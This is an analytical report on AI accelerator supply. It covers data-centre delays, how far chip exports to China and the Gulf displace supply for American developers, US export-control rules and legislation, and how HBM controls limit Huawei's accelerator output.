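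CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast because a developer was behind schedule with a data centre. Other sites simply take a long time. In Epoch AI's records, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, while six other American Stargate sites had none when Epoch AI last checked them between February and April.

While chips are scarce, a late data center mostly changes who gets them. If one developer's data center is unfinished, Nvidia can supply another developer whose data center is ready. Total computing power falls only when too few data centers are ready overall. Nadella's complaint and the evidence of individual delays are therefore compatible with Wei's account.

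When the stock of accelerators grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay at every site reduces running capacity by about 20%, as much as if a fifth of all accelerators ever sold had not been made. Nvidia's willingness to guarantee part of OpenAI's rent at a site in Ohio suggests it expects buildings to be scarce by 2028, when the site begins to open.

Money may become a tighter limit than chip supply. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use their savings. Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to increase capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, or by about 63%. Epoch AI says chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective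 each year. Together, these rates would support about 2.1 times as much new computing power in 2027 as in 2026, close to the growth that chip supply allows. If higher memory prices cancelled out the gain in cost-effectiveness, the multiple would be only 1.6.

The long-range forecasts look more vulnerable. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion. At that price, going from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 300 by the end of 2030 would cost about $16 trillion, or $3.2 trillion a year. That is two and a half times what Nvidia expects the largest hyperscalers to spend in 2027. Cheaper equipment or rapid growth in AI revenue could close the gap, but investors would probably become reluctant to fund the expansion before a shortage of ASML's machines limited it.

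### From world supply to a training run

Delays also matter to anyone using these forecasts to predict new models. Suppose TSMC packages an accelerator in early January 2027, and it ships in March and starts running between June and September. If it then joins a 90-day training run, the run ends between September and December. Extra packaging capacity at the start of 2027 will therefore have little effect on models released before the end of that year. If readers treat a forecast of chip sales as a forecast of training runs, its dates can easily be six months too early.

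The size of a training run depends much more on the developer's choices than on world supply. The largest run Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though developers have stopped publishing such figures for many newer models. SpaceX's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI called the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, was due to have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, about seven times Grok 4's total. The 42 million H100-equivalents probably running worldwide at the end of 2026 could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ in the same period, nearly 40 times as many.

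Epoch AI's 2024 forecast bridged that gap by assuming that a leading developer would use about 80% of its chips for training. Later spending estimates suggest that experiments and serving customers take far more than the remaining 20%, and that a final training run may use less than a tenth of a developer's annual computing budget. Halving the training share changes the forecast as much as halving the world's chip production, so forecasters should give that share its own range. They should also consider the size of the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than world supply has grown.

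World supply will matter more as the leading developers take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the computing power running at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year while the world's had tripled each year. If two developers start with 20% and keep growing at those rates, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could not outgrow the industry for long. A developer can now partly escape a shortage of HBM or N3 wafers by outbidding other users, but a shortage would then slow its growth almost as much as the world's.

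## What export licences have done to chip supply for American developers

Since 2025, Congress has argued over whether selling accelerators to China leaves fewer for American developers. Each accelerator sold abroad can reduce the supply to American buyers by zero, a half or one, depending on which input is scarce and what the exporter would have made instead. Nvidia's licensed sales to China have been too small to displace many accelerators so far, but American developers could lose a large number if those sales grow.

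### What one exported chip costs

Displacement is simplest for a finished chip. An H200 that Nvidia ships to Shanghai has a displacement of one if an American company would have bought it, and zero if none would have.

For chips that nobody has made yet, the loss is whatever Nvidia would have made from the same scarce input:

**displacement = (scarce input per exported chip ÷ scarce input per chip at home) × share of the input that suppliers can switch × share of the extra chips that go to buyers at home**

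The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia GPU that the United States has agreed to license for China. It uses the same logic die as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of HBM3E memory. The B300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, has 288 gigabytes of the same type of memory. The memory for one million H200s would equip about 490,000 B300s.

Counting DRAM dies gives almost the same answer. An H200 uses 48 dies, in six stacks of eight, and a B300 uses 96, in eight stacks of twelve. The two answers differ slightly because Nvidia makes only 141 of the H200's 144 gigabytes available to users.

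In computing power, the loss is bigger than China's gain. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H200, so 490,000 B300s equal about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, while China would get one million.

The table shows the loss for each possible binding constraint, assuming that suppliers can switch all of the input. The loss is the number of accelerators lost by all other buyers, not just Americans. The rows are alternatives, so their losses can't be added together.

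| Binding constraint | What one million H200s use | Accelerators lost |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 141 million gigabytes | 490,000 B300s |
| DRAM wafers that could make HBM4 | wafers for about 106 million gigabytes of HBM4 | 370,000 Rubins |
| 5-nanometre wafers | about 20,000 wafers | 500,000 B300s |
| N3 wafers | none directly | close to none |
| CoWoS, on the same lines | about 36,000 wafers | 570,000 B300s |
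| CoWoS, on lines nobody else needs | no scarce capacity | none |
| Buildings and power in the United States | none | none |

The loss of N3 capacity is close to zero because the H200 uses TSMC's older 5-nanometre family, though there may be some loss because TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to N3. If each wafer yields 50 good H200 dies, a million H200s need 20,000 wafers. Even if TSMC could have used the same tools to make 20,000 N3 wafers, Nvidia would have lost only about 100,000 Rubins, by SemiAnalysis's estimate of Rubins per wafer.

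Blackwell also uses the 5-nanometre process family, so the H200 and B300 would compete for wafers if those ran short. A B300 has two dies, each about as big as the H200's single die, so each H200 made would again displace about half a B300.

The packaging figure assumes that a CoWoS wafer holds 28 H200s or 16 B300s, both round numbers for illustration. The H200 uses CoWoS-S and the B300 uses CoWoS-L, so TSMC would have to convert its H200 lines before they could package B300s.

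If exports were banned, American buyers would get only some of the extra accelerators that could be made. Suppose HBM3E is the binding constraint, memory makers can redirect 90% of it, and American buyers get 70% of the extra B300s. Displacement then falls from 0.49 to 0.31 B300s per exported H200, so exporting a million H200s leaves American buyers with about 310,000 fewer B300s.

A million H200s would use about 3% of the HBM that customers wanted in 2026. That is a small share of the world's supply, but the 1.2 million H100-equivalents lost would be a lot for one developer, more than the 1.1 million planned for SpaceX's Colossus 2.

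### Whether exports pay for new capacity

Supporters of exports argue that foreign sales help American developers in the long run. A larger market brings Nvidia more revenue, which it can spend on research and on commitments to suppliers, who then build more capacity. If that effect is large enough, exports today could increase the number of accelerators available in the United States in a few years.

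Nvidia doesn't seem to lack the money to expand chip supply in 2026. Suppose it sells a million H200s to China for $30,000 each, makes them for $10,000 each and pays the US government a quarter of the price. It would earn $12.5 billion, less than half the $28.1 billion it returned to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026. The memory makers and TSMC are short of clean rooms and tools, and more Chinese revenue would not make those available sooner.

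Foreign demand could still encourage suppliers to expand, because a memory maker is less afraid of a glut if it expects China to buy when American demand falls. But Chinese demand is unreliable while either government can stop the sales. NVIDIA left Chinese data-centre sales out of its August forecast because of geopolitical uncertainty, so it was probably not ordering much new capacity for them.

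An H200 made in 2026 uses memory that other buyers want that year, while a new fab takes years to build. The long-run argument is more convincing when capacity has caught up with demand and suppliers are deciding whether to keep building.

### The case for putting American buyers first

In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the text in the Congressional Record, gives the supporters' argument that Americans were waiting many months for the newest chips while chip designers sold to countries under an American arms embargo and to countries close to them. Supporters said those sales used production capacity that would otherwise have served Americans.

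The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigned for the bill. Its statement, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* (MacKenzie), quotes a comparison of advanced chips to the "jet engine" of the American AI industry. According to press reports in November 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic backed the bill too. All three buy or rent large numbers of accelerators and would have gained from priority.

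Six senators from both parties also introduced a separate version, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It would have required chip designers to offer chips to American buyers by public notice before selling them to a "country of concern". Buyers would have had at least 15 business days to request the chips, and another 15 to take real steps towards completing the purchase.

The designer would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders. The bill defined a backlog as documented requests that the designer could not meet within normal delivery times. The definition covered requests for the chip itself and for any comparable chip that relied on "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply". That wording is broad enough to include a B300 that competes with an H200 for memory.

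The designer also could not export if it could reasonably foresee that, within 12 months, the sale would cause a backlog or reduce critical production capacity for American buyers. Under the bill, a company's statements to investors were evidence of what it could foresee. Nvidia has told investors to expect shortages through fiscal 2028, which would have made this certificate very hard to sign.

The separate version also allowed a "trusted United States person" to send chips to its own data centres in most other countries without the usual licence, provided it kept most of its computing power in the United States. This may help explain why the cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill that Nvidia opposed.

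### The case against the bill

Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. It also said that selling the H20, a weaker GPU for the Chinese market, had not reduced its supply of other products.

Researchers at two Washington think tanks were more concerned about Nvidia's position abroad. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the certification requirement would weaken the global market for American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compares the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May.

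The bill could have made American suppliers less reliable, because a foreign customer could have lost its order at any point during the notice period and the time allowed to complete a purchase, about six weeks in total. An American company could also have requested chips just to block a competitor's supply. The bill addressed this by requiring the Commerce Department to write rules for bad-faith requests.

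Nvidia's denial was more plausible in 2025 than it would be now. The H20 used CoWoS-S, which was no longer scarce by mid-2025. HBM has become scarcer since then, so it would be harder to make many extra chips for China without taking memory from other customers.

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill it passed on 9 October 2025, but Brookings notes that the House version left it out. Negotiators dropped the measure from the final defence act that December.

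### The H20 and the $4.5 billion charge

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within earlier export limits. It has only about 15% of an H200's computing speed, but the original version has 96 gigabytes of HBM. If memory makers could switch production to HBM3E, the memory in a million H20s would equip about 330,000 B300s. Selling those H20s to China would then give it about 150,000 H100-equivalents of computing power while leaving other buyers with over 800,000 fewer.

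On 9 April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, about 12% of its data-centre revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and parts it had agreed to buy.

Nvidia would not have needed such a large charge if it could easily have turned those parts into Blackwells for American customers. It first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and said the final figure was lower because it could reuse some materials. That suggests reuse saved less than a fifth of the value. In the following quarter, Nvidia also sold about $650 million of finished H20s to a customer outside China.

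The charge shows that a sudden ban gives American buyers little extra supply in the first few months, because suppliers have already made the parts. It is weaker evidence about later quarters, when Nvidia could order different parts. Spare CoWoS-S capacity appeared soon after H20 sales stopped, as one would expect if the ban freed packaging that Blackwell could not use. But Nvidia was also moving its other customers from Hopper to Blackwell at the time, which would also have freed CoWoS-S capacity.

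The Trump administration allowed H20 sales again that summer, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and sales stayed low. The episode therefore did not test how large exports affect chip supply for American developers during a shortage.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s and AMD could sell MI325Xs to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra (2026). In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

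The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets out the conditions. Officials now consider each licence application on its merits, rather than presuming they will refuse it, if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

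Chips must also pass tests at an independent laboratory in the United States before export. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still refuse exports to China from other countries by default. H200s from Asian factories therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government can collect its share through a 25% import duty of 14 January on certain advanced chips.

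Like the GAIN AI Act, the rule is meant to protect American buyers, but it does so differently.

| | GAIN AI Act, separate Senate version | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Americans get public notice and at least 15 business days to ask for the chips | no such right |
| American orders | no backlog for the chip or a comparable one | no delay to orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips, given normal lead times |
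| Production | no foreseeable cut in critical capacity for American buyers | no diversion of foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced process |
| Volume | no cap | exports of at most 50% of what the applicant has shipped to American users |
| Price | no better terms for foreign buyers | no condition |

The condition on delays covers new and existing orders for all of the applicant's advanced chips, so a delay to an American order for Rubins should stop an H200 shipment. But the phrase "normal lead times" weakens the condition. If customers normally wait a year during a shortage, Nvidia could say that a year's wait is not a delay.

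The condition on production protects foundry capacity but does not mention HBM or outside packaging. An H200 takes foundry capacity from Rubins or TPUs only indirectly. It is more likely to displace other chips by using memory they need, and American buyers have to rely on the condition about delays to prevent that.

The volume cap limits the total TPP of a chip that a company exports to China and Macau to half the total TPP of the same chip that it has shipped to American users since launch. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s in the United States, it could send one million to China. Nvidia doesn't publish the American total.

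Because the cap counts all shipments since launch, it does not tighten during a shortage. American customers bought many H200s in 2024 and 2025, before most of them moved to Blackwell. Nvidia could use those sales to justify a large shipment to China in a single quarter of 2026, as long as it met the other conditions.

The Bureau also depends heavily on what applicants tell it. Nvidia has to provide the American shipment figures and supporting data, and the Bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certificates. To check for displacement, officials would need to know what Nvidia could have made instead, and nobody outside Nvidia and its suppliers can judge that well.

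### How many H200s went to China

China was reluctant to buy the H200 from the start. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day the rule appeared, noted that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip.

In the quarter to July 2026, H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. That is less than $890 million, or fewer than 30,000 H200s, assuming a price of $30,000 each. The memory in those chips would have been enough for fewer than 15,000 B300s. By comparison, Nvidia's agreement with Amazon's cloud business alone averages about 250,000 GPUs a quarter.

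Displacement was probably even smaller, because Nvidia didn't use TSMC's packaging lines for these chips. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s for China when it learned that licences were coming. TSMC could keep its lines for other products. If Amkor's lines would otherwise have stood idle, the H200s displaced no other chips at the packaging stage, though they still needed HBM3E memory.

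Nvidia's profits don't clearly show whether it would favour Chinese buyers. It said in August that H200 sales lowered its overall gross margin, but a company short of memory should care more about profit per gigabyte of memory. Suppose an H200 sells for $30,000 and costs $10,000 to make, while a B300 sells for $50,000 and costs $12,500. The H200 has the lower margin, 67% against 75%, but earns $142 per gigabyte against the B300's $130. After Nvidia pays the US government a quarter of the H200's price, that $142 falls to $89. With these invented figures, the fee removes Nvidia's reason to put China first.

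Larger chip sales to China could reduce supply for other buyers, even though sales in 2026 were small. Before the licence requirement of April 2025, H20s brought in about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The same share of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would be about $13 billion. At $30,000 each, that would buy 430,000 H200s a quarter, or 1.7 million a year. If the supply of HBM3E limited production, other buyers would lose more than 800,000 B300s a year.

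Nvidia might not be able to reach that volume. It would have to restart or expand production of an older chip, and the cap could stop it first. Chinese officials could also keep discouraging purchases, partly to help China's own chipmakers. These obstacles could keep exports low, but they don't reduce the displacement from each chip that Nvidia does export.

### Sales to the Gulf

Gulf buyers get newer chips than China does. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300 combines Blackwell Ultra with an Nvidia CPU. If the limit counts individual GPUs, the two licences cover up to 70,000 GPUs, with as much HBM as about 143,000 H200s.

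The number of chips these sales displace does not depend on which chip input is scarce. A Blackwell GPU in Abu Dhabi uses the same wafers, memory and packaging as one in Texas, so if a buyer in Texas has a data centre ready, each export leaves American buyers with one fewer accelerator. The 70,000 GPUs in the two licences could therefore displace several times as many B300s as the H200s Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to July 2026 could have.

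In May 2025 the press reported a preliminary agreement for much larger sales to the Gulf, which would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. American developers could still use some of these chips. If Microsoft or Oracle owned them and rented them to OpenAI, for example, OpenAI would get the computing power but depend on a data centre abroad.

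Under that plan, American developers would most clearly lose the 100,000 chips a year going to G42, though G42 could rent some of them to Americans. The Gulf also offers land, energy and money. If American developers are short of powered buildings, chips might be running sooner in Abu Dhabi than in the United States.

Nvidia reports that sales to "sovereign" customers, a category that covers countries' national AI projects, grew by 35% in the quarter to July 2026 and more than tripled over a year, mostly through regional neoclouds. It does not give the Gulf's share, and its examples included companies in Armenia, India, Malaysia and Australia, so the growth can't be credited to the Gulf alone. The growth does suggest that friendly countries now buy far more of Nvidia's output than China does.

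The GAIN AI Act would have done little about this. The separate Senate version applied to countries under an American arms embargo and a few others, but not to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. The September amendment also covered countries that American intelligence judged to be hosting, or planning to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. It could have covered a Gulf state, but only after such a finding.

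### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had not treated providing computing power over a network as an export. A Chinese company that could not buy B300s could therefore rent them in another country.

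A new rule narrowed that option from 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical exports. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work.

The rule came during a crisis at Nvidia. 刘蕊 reports that Jensen Huang had resigned on 12 November after what the board described as personal conduct that did not meet the company's standards. On 17 November Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) linked the rule to the scandal in its headline, but the Bureau's announcement does not mention Nvidia.

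According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That is the computing power of about 760 H200s, so the limit covers even fairly small clusters. The threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among them.

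The other change requires exporters to get licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also restores licence requirements for three existing groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

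This rule could free more useful computing power for American developers than a ban on H200 sales would. Chinese companies that rent abroad can use Blackwells, which American developers also want. If those companies have to leave, the cloud company can rent the GPUs to someone else without waiting for TSMC or SK Hynix to make more chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

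How much capacity the licence requirement frees for American developers depends on how much Chinese companies were renting, and there is no public total. Some of the GPUs will go to European or Asian customers, and some Chinese customers will keep renting, either with a licence or below the threshold. American developers can use a distant data centre for inference more easily than for a large training run, which needs thousands of connected GPUs in one place.

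For new chips, the rule favours American cloud companies over local ones. Amazon could build in Malaysia without the new country licence that a local neocloud such as YTL would need. If the local company has to wait for its licence, Nvidia can send the chips to a site that is ready, perhaps in the United States. The American operator would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers, because the limit on remote access applies worldwide.

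Congress may add further limits through the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which would require licences for exports of certain chips. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that lawmakers had added the act to the fiscal 2027 defence bill in July, and that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions.

### How to measure displacement

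The Bureau could publish much of the missing information without naming customers. It already requires applicants to report how many of each licensed chip they have shipped in the United States. Quarterly totals for those shipments and for exports would show how close Nvidia is to the 50% cap and whether it sends chips to China in large batches while American buyers are waiting.

To work out what Nvidia would have made instead, researchers would need more than shipment totals. They would need to know how much HBM3E Nvidia had available, which of its products could use it, and whether Amkor had other customers for the packaging lines. They would also need waiting times for American orders by product and size of buyer, because an export might delay a university's order by six months without changing Microsoft's delivery date.

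A change in policy could provide a rough test of how much exports displace other chips. If Nvidia began to export 400,000 H200s a quarter and HBM3E were the limit, its B300 deliveries should fall below its earlier plans. Rubin deliveries should change less at first, because Rubin uses HBM4. If B300 deliveries stayed on plan, displacement would be low. Nvidia's current forecast is a useful baseline because it assumes no Chinese data-centre sales.

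Rental prices would be a less sensitive measure. Suppose exports cut the supply of B300s by 3%, and a 1% rise in price reduces demand by 0.5%. Rents would then rise by about 6%. B300 rents had already risen by more than 60% since launch, so the effect of exports would be very hard to pick out from prices alone.

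## What controls on memory and chipmaking tools have done to Chinese developers

The United States also limits what Chinese companies can buy to make their own accelerators. Since the end of 2024, HBM makers have needed an American licence to sell to these companies, and officials normally refuse it. Other rules restrict sales of chipmaking tools and TSMC's work for Chinese designers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of accelerators, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Huawei could probably get enough logic dies to make many more, but not enough HBM.

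### The rules on HBM, tools and foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) set the HBM limit at 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of a stack's area. A 100-square-millimetre stack would reach the limit at 200 gigabytes a second, and an HBM4 stack delivers more than 2,000. The Bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. The rule also covers HBM made abroad with American technology, so it applies to the Korean makers, who had until 31 December 2024 to comply.

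American and allied companies can still send HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to American- or allied-owned packaging plants in China, if they keep track of it. HBM already packaged with a logic die falls under the rules for accelerators. So when Nvidia exports an H200 to China under licence, the chip includes 141 gigabytes of HBM that Huawei could not have bought separately.

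The rule works only because so few companies make HBM. Akimitsu scores the market at 4,174 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of concentration, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Restrictions on chipmaking tools came at the same time. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

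The Bureau also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which determines the Chinese memory fabs that American suppliers can equip freely. The old definition covered DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 18 nanometres or less. Memory makers could stay outside it while adding bits by using more compact cells or stacking dies. The new definition covers DRAM with a cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

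The tool rules extend to foreign machines that contain even one chip made with American technology, but they exempt exports from certain allied countries. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this exemption leaves a large gap. Japan and the Netherlands often match American rules six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to buy years' worth of tools. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was also not on the Entity List as of September 2025.

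The third set of rules concerns foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise them to be suspicious of designs with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that a customer could have another company package a harmless-looking die into an accelerator. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires TSMC to presume, unless shown otherwise, that an advanced logic die is for a controlled accelerator, wherever the customer is. The presumption applies to chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

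According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a foundry can overcome the presumption by relying on a statement of the chip's performance from an approved or authorised designer. It can also package the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and certify that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit is up to about 40 billion, depending on the year.

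It is less clear whether the foundry rule fully applies. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had issued in the same week as the foundry rule. In the House Select Committee on China's *AI chipmaker end user restrictions undermined by loopholes*, the committee's chairman asked the Bureau to confirm that the foundry rule was still in effect. He said the announcement had left doubt about whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. The Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) later moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December 2026. The Bureau has therefore probably not abandoned the rule, but the extension doesn't settle whether TSMC can send those dies.

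### The stockpiles that delayed the shortage

Huawei built most of its 2025 Ascend accelerators from foreign parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the HBM rule's announcement and its compliance date. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, uses eight stacks, so Samsung's shipments in that month were enough for 875,000 of these accelerators, more than Huawei's entire output in 2025.

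Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put that output at 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI puts it at 800,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI draws on some of SemiAnalysis's estimates. Patel and colleagues rejected a reported figure of 200,000. A 910C has two logic dies and the older 910B has one, so 805,000 accelerators need about 1.5 million dies, roughly half of what Huawei had obtained from TSMC.

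### Logic dies are not the limit

SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to take over as the TSMC dies run out. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its yields on large dies are poor. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, then:

**die yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)**

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of the roughly 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. A wafer would then yield about 14 working dies for the 910C or 50 for the 950. Even though each die is smaller, the 950 would give Huawei more than twice as much working silicon per wafer.

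At those yields, and with a fifth of packages failing, the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 130,000 wafers, or 11,000 a month. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 a year later. Huawei would need about a fifth of that capacity, even if it had no TSMC dies to use.

Patel and colleagues forecast that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1.2 million accelerators in 2025 and over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. The 2026 figure depends heavily on yield. Five million 910Cs would take all of SMIC's advanced capacity at 14 good dies a wafer, while the same number of 950s would take less than a third of that capacity.

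China's negotiating position also suggests that memory is the limit. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography or access to TSMC.

### Where Huawei's memory comes from in 2026

Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the memory available for each product. The last column converts its numbers using the chips' published speeds.

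| Accelerator | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | ordinary low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

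Half of the accelerators don't use HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic, so slow memory limits it less. To write its answer, the model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly, and Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which handles that stage. The 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR.

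This split explains much of the disagreement about Huawei's output in 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer accelerators in 2026 than in 2025, and under a million without more foreign HBM. They thought ordinary DRAM was too slow for large-scale inference with leading models. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make nearly twice as many accelerators as in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's total is 750,000, slightly fewer than in 2025, so the earlier forecast was about right for accelerators with HBM.

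The stockpile estimate depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes after packaging losses, which left enough for 280,000 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. If Huawei had received only 60% of the stacks, the stockpile would have been almost empty by 2026, apart from the memory saved by smuggling.

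Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung parts that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. It attributed their unusually high revenue to smuggling and divided it by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte to estimate the amount smuggled. Epoch AI calls the result speculative because the higher revenue could have other causes and the estimate leaves out any other smugglers.

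### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT is the main hope for replacing the stockpile. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people familiar with the company's plans. One said in October that CXMT expected to begin limited HBM3E production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips met the specification, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign HBM3E.

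The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had already begun making HBM3E in small quantities. The two accounts differ mainly on whether to count this output as samples or production. TrendForce adds that CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027, and that the chip designer Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are testing the memory.

These reports suggest that Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM is optimistic. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator, so accelerators using wafers that CXMT starts in November or December will reach customers in the spring of 2027. Huawei could have made 240,000 950DTs in 2026 only if CXMT or XMC was already producing enough of an older type of HBM, such as HBM3.

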